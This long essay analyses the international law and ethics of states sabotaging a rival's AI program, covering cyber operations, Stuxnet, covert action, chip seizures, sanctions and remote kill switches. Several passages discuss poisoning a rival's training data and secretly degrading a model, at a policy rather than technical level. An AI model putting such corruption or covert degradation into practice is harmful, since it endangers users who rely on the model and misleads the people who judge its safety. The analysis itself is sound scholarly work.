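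Lawyers also disagree about whether very small uses of force fall under Article 2(4) at all. Olivier Corten thinks an act must reach a minimum gravity to count, so kidnapping one suspect abroad or boarding one ship may breach sovereignty or the law of the sea without being "force" in the Charter's sense. Tom Ruys opposes a general exemption and points to small clashes in which governments invoked the ban on force. If wrecking one crate of chips falls below the minimum, a state might excuse it as a countermeasure, but if it counts as force, however slight, only consent, Security Council authorization or self-defense can make it lawful.

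Some advocates of a halt to AI development want to rely on the right of self-defense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's model treaty, invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require preemptive action. But Article 51 requires an armed attack, though many states accept that they may also act against an imminent one. Building a dangerous AI is not an armed attack, and in most cases it is not the last step before one.

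The treaty could do more between its own members, who would agree that sabotage, seizures and strikes that meet its conditions are not acts of aggression. That amounts to consenting to them in advance. But the consent might not hold if a member withdrew it before the strike, since the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

### When a cyber operation counts as force

Governments now agree that the Charter's rules cover cyber operations, although its drafters were thinking of armies. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of cyber law by an international group of experts led by Schmitt, took the "scale and effects" test from the Nicaragua judgment and applied it to uses of force as well as armed attacks. Under this test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its consequences are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Many governments have adopted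 this approach, and Schmitt and Pakkam found none that objects to it.

The clear cases of force involve physical harm. Poland's example is permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel's is hacking a railway network to make trains collide. New Zealand would treat disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling as an armed attack if it caused serious damage and loss of life. By analogy, shutting off a data center's cooling so that thousands of chips burn out would probably be force. This is so even if a private company owns the chips. Iran's position explicitly protects privately owned vital infrastructure.

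Operations that break nothing physical are harder to classify. The Tallinn experts listed factors that governments would probably consider, including how severe, immediate and invasive the operation is, whether it is military in character, and what it targets. Only severity can settle the matter alone. France also considers who ordered the operation and what effects they intended. By these criteria, a military cyber command that ruins a model built for missile defense is closer to using force than a spy agency that ruins a shopping assistant, even if both use the same technique.

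A few governments go further and are open to counting economic damage as force. Norway thinks that digital sabotage of a country's banking system may qualify if it causes widespread economic harm. The Netherlands and Denmark say only that they can't rule this out. A ruined training run might cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, but that is far from a national financial crisis. There is more disagreement about what counts as an armed attack. Gill and Ducheine would include a cyberattack without physical damage if it crippled essential state functions for a long time, but they admit that opinion is sharply divided.

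If a cyber operation qualifies as an armed attack, the victim may respond with missiles if that is necessary and proportionate. In UVA Today's *Big Data and War*, Paul Stephan, a law professor at the University of Virginia, proposes a norm that states never respond with arms to an attack on data that causes no direct physical injury to people or property. This would lower the risk of war after a corrupted training run, but it would also make corrupting one safer for the saboteur.

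### The legal case for sabotaging China's AI

An operation that isn't force can still break other rules. One is the ban on intervention, which the International Court of Justice explained in the Nicaragua judgment. A state breaks this ban when it uses coercion to influence a decision that another state is entitled to make freely, such as the choice of its economic system or foreign policy. A propaganda campaign against a rival's AI policy usually wouldn't be coercive. The other is respect for sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, but states disagree about how this rule applies to computer networks.

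The most detailed legal study of sabotaging an AI program is *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), a book chapter by Gary Corn of American University and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University. It examines whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations against the data that China uses to develop AI. Corn and Jensen chose data because China collects so much of it, and because small changes to the training data can greatly change how a model behaves. Their main example is corrupting this data, known as data poisoning, but they also consider blocking access to it.

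*Attacking Big Data*, a 2024 summary in Articles of War, first asks whether China's AI development gives the United States a legal right to respond. It concludes that the development is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defense. Because states may do research, the development is also not a prohibited intervention in most cases, so it would not normally justify countermeasures.

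The American operation would therefore have to be lawful without any excuse, and Corn and Jensen think it could be. Data poisoning and most other cyber operations are unlikely to count as force, even some that disrupt or block a system. They note that many lawyers regard Stuxnet as a use of force, but that no state has officially said so. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage illegal in itself, just as there is none for espionage. States have long practiced sabotage in peacetime. In 1916, when the United States was still neutral in the First World War, German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbor.

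Corn and Jensen worry most about the ban on intervention. They think the saboteur's intent is decisive. If the United States corrupts data to dictate China's actions, or to deprive China of a prerogative that international law protects, the operation may be coercive and therefore illegal. Whether the data is public or private doesn't affect whether the act is coercive, but it may affect whether the matter is China's alone to decide. The answer also depends on where the data came from and how valuable it is at its current stage of AI development. They recommend deciding case by case, because there is little if any state practice on coercive cyber interventions.

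They conclude that "carefully crafted" operations below the level of force might not violate international law, but they don't advocate such operations.

This conclusion seems right about force but optimistic about intervention. China has a public strategy to become the leading AI power by 2030, and choosing such a strategy is the kind of economic decision the Nicaragua judgment protects. An operation that slightly slows one project may leave that choice intact, but one meant to make the whole strategy fail looks much more like depriving China of a prerogative.

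Sabotage is even more likely to count as coercion under MAIM. Secret sabotage doesn't pressure anyone into a decision, because the victim may think its own engineers made a mistake. But a deterrent works only if the rival's government knows about the threat and changes its policy to avoid it, which is close to the definition of coercion. A state that uses sabotage to deter therefore has a weaker legal case than one that only wants the rival's model to fail.

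Corn and Jensen's argument also leaves a practical problem. In *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore points out that civilian and military systems share and reuse data, so poison meant for one can spread to the other and may be impossible to remove. The rules protecting civilians in war would cover some of this harm, but they apply only once an armed conflict has begun, and most data poisoning happens before then. White would fill the gap with the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that applies principles of humanity to cases that treaties don't cover, but concedes that most lawyers think it doesn't apply in peacetime.

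### States that treat every intrusion as a breach

In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 members, took the position that any unauthorized access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, whatever the effects. Under that rule, breaking into a foreign network to sabotage it is illegal however carefully the sabotage is designed. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, an analysis for Lawfare, says France holds a similar view. Austria has extended the rule to industrial espionage, and Kurosaki asks why a chip manufacturer's network should have this protection and an AI developer's should not.

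Most Western governments take a middle position, agreeing with the *Tallinn Manual* that a cyber operation breaches sovereignty only if it causes physical damage, stops something working, or interferes with government functions. Stealing a model's weights does none of these, since the owner's copy still works. Poisoning a model's data might count as causing a loss of function, but perhaps only after the model misbehaves, months or years later. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a position. Both have powerful spy agencies whose work would constantly break the stricter rule.

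Kurosaki thinks this freedom increasingly works against the United States and Britain. Both now describe AI systems and computing infrastructure as strategic assets, and both have signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative that commits its members to protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control." Yet if a rival stole the weights of an American model or secretly poisoned its training data, the United States would have no clear basis for calling the intrusion illegal, because its own legal position leaves it free to sabotage Chinese AI.

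Kurosaki believes that customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law, is moving towards the African Union's view. The fact that states often hack each other doesn't refute this, because the Court said in the Nicaragua judgment that a state which breaks a rule but denies or excuses its conduct tends to confirm the rule. China, for example, denied stealing the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government in 2015, and did not claim a right to them. A saboteur who hides or denies an operation against an AI laboratory also strengthens the stricter rule.

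Customary law gives heavy weight to the practice of the states most affected, so a count of states doesn't settle the question. Several of the strongest cyber powers have not accepted that every intrusion breaches international law. For now, the African Union's 55 members and some European governments consider corrupting a training run from abroad illegal, while the United States might consider it legal. China has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015 and would surely treat such an operation as a violation.

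### Countermeasures and necessity

A state whose operation breaks a rule may still have an excuse, usually that the operation was a countermeasure. In the 1970s, France broke an aviation agreement by stopping an American airline from changing to a smaller plane in London on its way from the West Coast to Paris. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This would normally have been a breach too, but arbitrators accepted it as a proportionate response.

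The International Law Commission sets strict limits on countermeasures:

- They must respond to an actual breach of international law. A state that wrongly believes there was one is responsible for its mistake.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- They must aim to make the other state comply or pay for the damage, not to punish it, and must be reversible as far as possible.
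- They must be proportionate to the injury.
- The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

Sabotaging an AI program within these limits would be hard. A state can hardly send a demand first if it wants to keep the sabotage secret, although the Commission allows urgent measures to protect a state's rights and Britain says that it need not always give notice of a cyber countermeasure. The damage from poisoned data may be irreversible. A countermeasure is also excused only against the state that did wrong. If a Chinese company trains its model in a rented data center in Malaysia, China's breach would not excuse a violation of Malaysia's sovereignty.

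The other excuse, necessity, doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After salvage attempts failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Lawyers often cite this case as an example of necessity. The case resembles the loss-of-control argument for stopping an AI program, because the ship's owners were not planning to attack anyone.

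Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets the conditions under which a state can plead necessity to excuse an otherwise unlawful act. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. A state that helped to cause the situation cannot plead necessity. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested, and doubts that hidden damage to an AI system could count as an imminent peril.

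A dispute over dams on the Danube shows how both excuses can fail. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build the dams together, but Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing the danger to the environment. Czechoslovakia then diverted most of the river to run its own power plant. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against both. Hungary could not plead necessity, because the dangers were uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them. Hungary had wronged Czechoslovakia by stopping work, but diverting the river was a disproportionate response.

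The Court also said that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. This reading is more helpful than the ordinary meaning of "imminent" to a state that fears superintelligence, but experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely, so few could call it inevitable. A government whose own companies are racing to build the same technology would also struggle to meet the condition that it has not contributed to the situation, because it has helped to create the peril. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would be a poor defense for bombing a data center in another country.

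### Does developing dangerous AI break an existing duty?

No general treaty prohibits developing dangerous AI, and customary law does little to limit the development of weapons, let alone civilian software. If such development were illegal, other states might at least be able to take countermeasures. The Nicaragua judgment held that states may arm as they please unless they have accepted a limit. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds "glaring inadequacies" in how the UN Charter and the law of war regulate peacetime military preparations, especially those that use new technology. To address them, Lubin proposes developing a body of law on just preparation for war.

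In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three legal scholars in Hong Kong, argue that states have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious and irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

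Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and note that existing rules don't address extinction. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A court could accept Druzin and colleagues' reasoning, but a government that relied on it to justify a countermeasure would take a considerable legal risk.

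Even if they are right, the duty is to regulate, so a state would breach it by failing to supervise its laboratories properly, not merely by having advanced ones. A countermeasure could aim only to make the state regulate, so it would have to end once the state had adopted adequate rules. Every state with an unregulated frontier laboratory would be in breach, probably including the one that wanted to respond. And if the duty protects humanity in general, it isn't clear which state is injured. The International Law Commission called countermeasures by uninjured states controversial and left open whether they are lawful.

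Countermeasures are easier to justify when an AI program depends on some other wrong. If a rival broke into an American laboratory and stole a model's weights, the theft would breach sovereignty on the African Union's view, and the United States could take countermeasures to make the rival stop using them. To make that argument, however, the United States would have to accept a rule on sovereignty that it has avoided accepting. If a state exceeded an agreed limit on training runs, the breach would be clearer and would allow countermeasures against that state, but still not force.

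### The rules applied to four cases

Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that include bribing or coercing insiders to tamper with a model, and hacking that quietly degrades its training. Quite different rules apply to insider tampering, hacking, seizures, sanctions and strikes. The table covers cases in which the rival has not attacked anyone.

| Case | Is it a use of force? | Other rules it may break | What could make it lawful |
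|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run, with no physical damage | Probably not | Sovereignty, which states interpret differently; intervention, if coercive | Perhaps nothing needed on the American view; otherwise a countermeasure or, rarely, necessity |
| Seizing a chip shipment | Not in the state's own port; disputed on a foreign ship at sea | Trade treaties in port; freedom of navigation at sea | Domestic law in port; at sea, usually the consent of the state whose flag the ship flies |
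| Sanctioning a laboratory | No | Trade or investment treaties | Usually nothing needed; a countermeasure if it breaks a treaty |
| Striking a data center | Yes, and probably an armed attack | Sovereignty, intervention and perhaps the law of war | Self-defense, the Security Council or the host state's consent |

Whether corrupting a training run is lawful can depend on where the saboteur is. An agent who enters the country to tamper with the data has a weaker legal case than a hacker abroad, because even governments that tolerate remote intrusions usually object to foreign agents operating on their soil. The legal assessment also changes if the corrupted model later controls machinery and someone dies. Governments that judge an operation by its effects would then have to decide whether the saboteur could reasonably have expected the death.

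A seizure at sea is legally much riskier than one in port. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. Other navies may board it without permission only in a few cases, such as suspected piracy, and chip smuggling isn't one of them. Stopping a single ship might not count as a use of force if Corten is right. A navy that closed a rival's ports to all chip shipments would be imposing a blockade, which the General Assembly's 1974 definition lists as an act of aggression. The pacific blockade of 1850 would be illegal today for the same reason.

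Sanctions carry the least legal risk. The International Law Commission classes many embargoes as retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation and so needs no legal justification. In the 1980s the United States cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and later banned all trade with it. The International Court of Justice did not consider these measures a prohibited intervention, but it found that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. A state that wants to sanction a laboratory should therefore check its treaty commitments to the laboratory's home country. Freezing a state's assets is more likely to need a legal justification than freezing a company's.

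A strike on a data center has the fewest justifications, and it triggers the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the Geneva Conventions apply whenever one state uses armed force against another, however briefly, so even a single missile must be aimed at a military objective. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written after the strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, says that a commercial data center can become a military objective if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that lawyers have not settled whether the data inside can itself be a target. The staff are civilians and lose their protection only while they directly participate in hostilities.

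Under this test, a data center training a system for a rival's armed forces may be a military objective, but one training a civilian model that its developers might lose control of probably isn't. Even a terrible accident would not contribute to military action. Fear of losing control is therefore the weaker legal ground for a strike, although it gives the better moral argument for limited force that harms only property.

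## Is covert sabotage or cyberattack easier to justify than a strike?

If force that damages only property is easier to justify than force that kills, a government that fears a rival's AI program has a reason to prefer sabotage to bombs. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, the worm that broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The plant had not hurt anyone, but the attackers feared what it would make possible.

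### What Stuxnet did

The best-known account of the cyberattack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant comes from participants who spoke to the *New York Times* in 2012. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio 2015) reprints much of it as a teaching case for the Red Cross. When Iran resumed enriching uranium at Natanz in 2006, President George W. Bush had few good ways to respond. European allies were divided over what sanctions would cost them, and after Iraq he had little credibility on other countries' weapons. Israel wanted to strike the plant. Bush reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option besides supporting an Israeli attack and continuing to negotiate (Aanonsen 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*). American and Israeli agencies built a cyberweapon and tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

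The first attacks, in 2008, were small. Centrifuges spun out of control while operators saw normal readings, and the planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. David Sanger, who wrote the *Times* article, said in an interview published by Michigan Public (2012) that the Iranians fired people and took machines offline while they looked for the fault.

In the summer of 2010 the worm escaped from Natanz and spread around the world. American officials blamed an error in the code, perhaps in a change the Israelis had made. President Obama, who had inherited the operation, let it continue. By the end of September the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to figures from the security company Symantec cited in MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011).

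The damage at Natanz is less certain. The participants said that the last attacks, a few weeks after the escape, temporarily knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, also estimate a loss of about 1,000, but in late 2009 or early 2010 and from a peak of 8,692 installed. They inferred the loss from inspectors' reports and could not rule out bad manufacturing as the cause. Zetter (2011) gives later estimates that Iran replaced 1,000 to 2,000 machines within a few months, compared with a normal rate of about 800 a year. Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

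Estimates of the delay vary even more. Sanger reported that the official internal estimate was 18 months to two years, but some outside experts told him that Iran had recovered fairly quickly. According to Iran Times, Albright and colleagues judged in February 2011 that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who saw at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and suggests that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance.

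Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Nobody knows how much Iran would have produced without Stuxnet, so this growth doesn't prove that the attack failed. But a government can hardly justify an attack by the delay it caused if experts still can't say whether it caused any.

Iran did not retaliate for Stuxnet with conventional force, but it built up its own cyber forces, and in 2012 it destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It also disrupted American banks, though Aanonsen notes that analysts disagree about whether this was revenge for Stuxnet or for sanctions. Some writers credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. But Stuxnet did not permanently replace a strike. Saboteurs hit Natanz again in 2021, and Israel and the United States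 attacked it along with other sites in June 2025 (Albright and Faragasso, *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*).

### A duty to prefer code to bombs

Denning and Strawser (2014) argue in *Moral Cyber Weapons* that a military must replace a justified physical attack with a cyberattack whenever it can do so "without a significant loss of capability." They reason from the principle that anyone who orders others to pursue a good goal should avoid unnecessary risk and harm. Suppose soldiers can stop an enemy unit with a huge bomb that would also kill bystanders, a smaller bomb that would destroy only the unit's building, or a weapon that would harm only the enemy soldiers. If all three would work equally well, they must use the last.

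A remote attack doesn't endanger the attacker's own people, and it may not kill anyone on the other side. *Just Short of Cyberwar* (Lewis 2020) cites a 2017 judgment that no cyber capability had ever killed anybody, though such deaths would be hard to trace and some may have been missed. The damage can also be easier to repair. A bombed power grid may take years to rebuild, while one that an attacker has only switched off could be running again within hours or days.

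This argument applies only if the physical attack would itself have been just. Denning and Strawser take no position on whether anyone was entitled to attack Natanz. A government can't justify sabotage by comparing it with a strike it had no right to carry out, just as a man who slashes his neighbor's tires can't defend himself by saying he could have burned the car. Sabotage may still be justified where a strike would not be, but then the government has to compare it with its real alternatives. For Bush these included an Israeli strike. A government that would never bomb a rival's data center should compare sabotage with negotiating or doing nothing.

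Reversibility is also a limited advantage. If a laboratory can restore its systems in two days, the attacker has gained about two days. To gain months, the attacker must destroy equipment or ruin work that takes months to repeat. Denning and Strawser mention proposals for attacks that the attacker could undo. A state could disable a program this way and then offer to restore it in return for inspections, but it would have to admit to the attack.

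### Spread, reuse and frequent use

Stuxnet shows how hard it is to confine an attack to its target. The military ethicist George Lucas defends it partly because it physically damaged only the centrifuges. Denning and Strawser reply that it also harmed the owners of the other infected computers, who had to spend time and money removing it. They leave open whether slight harm to many people is better than severe harm to a few. In this case the slight harm was surely better, since 100,000 nuisances are not as bad as one death. But side effects can be worse. The Slammer worm disrupted emergency phone lines and disabled a safety monitor at a nuclear power plant, and either failure could have killed people.

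Others can also copy a cyber weapon once they find it. Van Dine (2017), in *After Stuxnet*, agrees that the attack endangered no lives at Natanz, but warns that Stuxnet's code is now widely available and that a group seeking to cause harm might use a less precise weapon against a nuclear power plant. Aanonsen thinks the fear of direct reuse was misplaced, because Stuxnet's developers had written the destructive part specifically for Natanz. Even if Aanonsen is right about the code, others can still learn from an attack what is possible.

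Making Stuxnet so specific took years of planning. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that increasing a cyber operation's speed, intensity or control usually means losing some of the other two. If Maschmeyer is right, the moral case for cyber sabotage is weakest in an emergency. A state that believes its rival is weeks from superintelligence will want a fast, severe attack, and so will have the least control over who gets hurt.

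Another worry is that states will attack too readily when attacks are cheap. Denning and Strawser answer that their principle permits only cyberattacks that replace a just physical attack, and that the possibility of misuse later shouldn't override a duty now. They add that cheaper means might persuade governments to act in just causes they would otherwise neglect. The first reply establishes what governments ought to do, but doesn't show that they will do it. Stuxnet was expensive, and in 2013 Lindsay took it as evidence that building such weapons is harder than people assume. AI tools have since made programming much cheaper.

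### Secrecy as a separate problem

A state can launch a cyberattack openly or blow up a building in secret. The National Interest's *The Logic of Covert Action* argues that covert action differs from other action only in being deniable, so whether to act is a separate question from whether to act covertly. Barry, in *Managing Covert Political Action*, applies the just war tests to covert operations and says that their advocates must also show why secrecy is necessary.

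In *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, the political theorist Charles Beitz (1989) objects that covert action is often manipulative and sometimes anonymous, and asks whether any form of accountability could keep it under control in a democracy. He cites a definition of manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the presumed will of those it affects. Stuxnet fits this definition, since its designers wanted the engineers at Natanz to doubt themselves. If the attack was otherwise justified, though, deceiving the engineers was probably no worse than an ambush in war.

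It is more troubling when a government deceives its own legislature and citizens. In September 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to organize a coup in Chile to keep Salvador Allende, the socialist who had come first in the presidential election, out of office. Barry recounts that the agency was told to hide the plan from the State and Defense Departments and the American ambassador. Congress didn't know either. The CIA's own analysts had concluded that the United States had no vital interests in Chile and that an Allende government would not significantly change the world balance of power. Secrecy excluded many of the people who might have raised these points before the order was carried out.

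Barry traces the attitude behind such operations to the early Cold War. In 1954 a panel appointed by President Eisenhower described an enemy bent on world domination and said, "There are no rules in such a game." The Soviet threat seemed grave enough to justify many covert operations without a more specific reason. Fear of superintelligence could have the same effect. If officials believe that a rival's AI might end their country's independence or kill everyone, almost any sabotage will seem proportionate, and because the operation is secret, nobody outside their circle can question that belief.

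Colby (1989), a former director of the CIA, defends covert action in *Public Policy Secret Action*. He argues that even a democracy must keep some secrets, and would judge operations by self-defense and proportionality. Beitz calls Colby's idea of self-defense "extremely elastic". Treverton (1989), in *Imposing a Standard*, suggests more practical tests. A president should ask whether the operation could survive exposure halfway through, whether it contradicts public policy, what signal it would send and to whom, and what to do if it fails. Sabotaging a rival's laboratory while negotiating a treaty on AI safety would contradict public policy. If the sabotage were exposed, the rival would also conclude that the talks had been a cover. And since sabotage usually only delays a program, the government should decide in advance whether it is willing to do it again.

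Secrecy also prevents a state from warning its target or stating its terms. If engineers mistake sabotage for a faulty cooling system, they learn nothing about why another government fears their work.

The victim may also blame the wrong people. After Stuxnet, Iranians lost their jobs for something the American and Israeli governments had done. A sabotaged Chinese laboratory might suspect its own staff, a domestic competitor, the United States or Russia. Denning and Strawser think such doubt would make a government hesitate to retaliate, for fear of hitting an innocent party. It might, but a government that already strongly suspects one party may not wait for proof.

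Still, deniability has an advantage, because it lets the victim play down the damage and avoid a fight. Denning and Strawser say Iran did this after Stuxnet. The political scientist Austin Carson has found a similar pattern in older conflicts, including the Spanish Civil War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. According to War on the Rocks (2019), Carson thinks secrecy helps leaders keep a war limited by shielding them from hawks at home who would demand a stronger response. But secrecy also keeps others who might object from learning about the operation.

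A government can keep some of this benefit and still accept some scrutiny. It could publicly debate and legislate which AI programs it would sabotage and on what evidence, get the consent of a small group of legislators for each operation, and keep only the operation secret. It could also disclose the operation later. Cole, in *Covert Operations*, describes a "dirty hands" view under which leaders who authorize certain covert acts must publicly admit guilt afterwards and explain why they thought the acts were necessary. Anyone planning sabotage should expect exposure anyway, since Stuxnet became public only about two years after the first attacks.

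The philosopher Cécile Fabre sets a stricter standard in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), a book on the ethics of espionage. According to All Souls College, her Oxford college, she holds that spying is justified only when it protects people from violations of their fundamental rights. On this view, a state may spy on a foreign laboratory to find out whether its work threatens people's lives, but not simply to help its own companies make money. Fabre explicitly excludes sabotage from her book, but if spying needs such a serious purpose, sabotage surely needs one at least as serious, because it does more harm. Spying should also come first, because a state that hasn't looked closely at a program has little basis for sabotaging it.

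### Hospitals and banks in the same building

Lucas would permit a cyberattack that aims mainly at military infrastructure, weakens an enemy's ability to launch highly destructive attacks, and harms no civilians or little civilian infrastructure. Stuxnet arguably met this standard, since its target, Natanz, held centrifuges and little else. Many data centers that train AI also run services for hospitals, banks and the public, so an attack that shut down a shared commercial data center probably would not meet it, even if it damaged no machines.

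Bombing the same building would interrupt the same services for much longer, so sabotage is the lesser harm. But governments may use sabotage against buildings they would never consider bombing. *Moral Cyber Weapons* does not support this, because Denning and Strawser say that a cyberattack causing widespread civilian harm is ruled out if the equivalent bombing would be.

An attack that is reversible for an AI developer may also be irreversible for other people who depend on the data center. A six-hour outage barely matters to the developer, who can resume training from a saved copy. But if a hospital that uses the same data center can't see a patient's allergies during those six hours, the patient may die. A government considering such an attack would therefore have to find out who else uses the data center and how long they could manage without it, which may be harder than locating the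 chips.

If malware used to sabotage an AI laboratory spread, it could also do more damage than Stuxnet did outside its intended target. Stuxnet left most infected computers largely unharmed because it was designed to disrupt an unusual industrial setup. AI developers use many of the same chips and programs as other companies, so malware made to disable their equipment could damage many more machines.

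### A model that is secretly worse

An attacker might damage an AI model without its developers noticing. Denning and Strawser leave this kind of case open. They argue for a duty to prefer cyberattacks to physical weapons, but say it doesn't apply to feeding an enemy false information, as Stuxnet did to the operators at Natanz, because no physical weapon has an obvious equivalent.

False readings helped to break centrifuges at Natanz, but false results in an AI laboratory could mislead the people who decide whether a model is safe. An attacker who feared that developers would lose control of their AI would then have made that danger worse. The harm could also outlast the operation. Once developers learn that foreign agents tamper with their models, they may mistake real signs that a system is escaping their control for more sabotage.

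Hidden damage makes more sense if the attacker fears domination, because a model that performs badly is less useful for conquest. But if an army relies on the damaged model to identify incoming missiles, a false alarm could start the war the sabotage was meant to prevent.

Covert sabotage can harm civilians more than a strike. Suppose doctors use a secretly damaged model to check drug doses, and the damage causes one dangerous error in every 100,000 consultations. With 10 million consultations a month, that is 100 dangerous errors a month. If 5 percent of them are fatal, 30 patients will die in six months. A missile that hit the data center at night might kill ten people. The attacker would know roughly how many people the missile had killed, but might never learn about the patients.

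A saboteur who corrupts a model has a duty to track where it goes and to warn users before they rely on it. The warning would reveal the sabotage and probably end the delay it caused to the program, so the saboteur will be tempted to stay silent. A government that isn't prepared to give the warning should not tamper with a model that people might use. Disabling chips is much safer in this respect, because people won't keep relying on a machine that has visibly stopped working.

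## Are seizing chips and imposing sanctions milder than force?

A state can keep chips from a rival's AI program without damaging them. It can forbid its companies to sell them, confiscate them from smugglers, or freeze the money that would pay for them. Headlines tend to call all of these measures "sanctions" or "seizure", which hides an important moral difference between refusing to provide something and taking it away. A landlord who declines to rent a man a garage has taken nothing from him, but a landlord who changes the lock while the man's car is inside has taken something, even if the car is undamaged.

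A state that refuses to sell chips to a foreign laboratory does not wrong it, because the laboratory has no right to buy them. Making other countries refuse as well is harder to justify. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), one proposal in the US Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. American pressure would then stop a Dutch company from selling to a Chinese company even when both want the sale.

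It also matters whether a measure needs armed enforcement, since armed people may end up killing someone.

| Measure | What the target loses | Armed enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | A purchase it had no right to | No |
| Confiscating smuggled chips at home | Goods that someone traded illegally | Ordinary policing |
| Stopping a ship abroad | Cargo it may lawfully own | Yes, unless the ship's owner or flag state agrees |
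| Disabling chips already sold | The use of its own hardware | No |
| Taking over a foreign-owned chip firm | Control of its own company | Rarely, since courts and officials can usually do it |
| Freezing assets | The use of its own money | No |

### Smugglers, ships and bank accounts

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into chip smuggling. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said the network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, and that officers had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The smugglers had broken a law that applied to them and could contest the loss of their property before a judge, so the seizures were policing and can be justified without a theory of limited force. On the same day, President Trump said that Nvidia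 could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The seizures were still lawful, but the government could hardly claim that keeping those chips out of China had been a matter of survival.

Stopping a ship abroad is different because the people on board may never have been subject to the boarding state's laws. A state can sometimes avoid an armed boarding by asking the owner to divert the ship. In October 2003, American and British intelligence learned that the German-owned *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The owner agreed to send the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts.

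An asset freeze needs no weapons, and the money still belongs to its owner, who may get it back. But a freeze can last for years. In 2001 the United Nations and the European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom they suspected of financing terrorism. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his right to be heard by not showing him the evidence against him, and the UN removed him from its list in 2012. A state that froze a foreign AI researcher's savings on secret intelligence could easily repeat this injustice. It would also have to show that the researcher was responsible for the danger and did not merely work near the people who were.

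### Chips that reveal where they are

Chips are easier to smuggle because their makers often lose track of them after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometers. The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may have been busy.

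A location check takes only some privacy from a chip's owner, but an off switch that the seller controls could take away the use of the chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches. If a seller disclosed such a switch and the buyer accepted it, using it on a smuggled chip would enforce a contract, much as a rental company might disable a car that a customer had driven into a country the contract ruled out. Using a secret switch would be covert sabotage, prepared at the factory. In both cases, the seller would have to consider who else was using the chips before turning them off.

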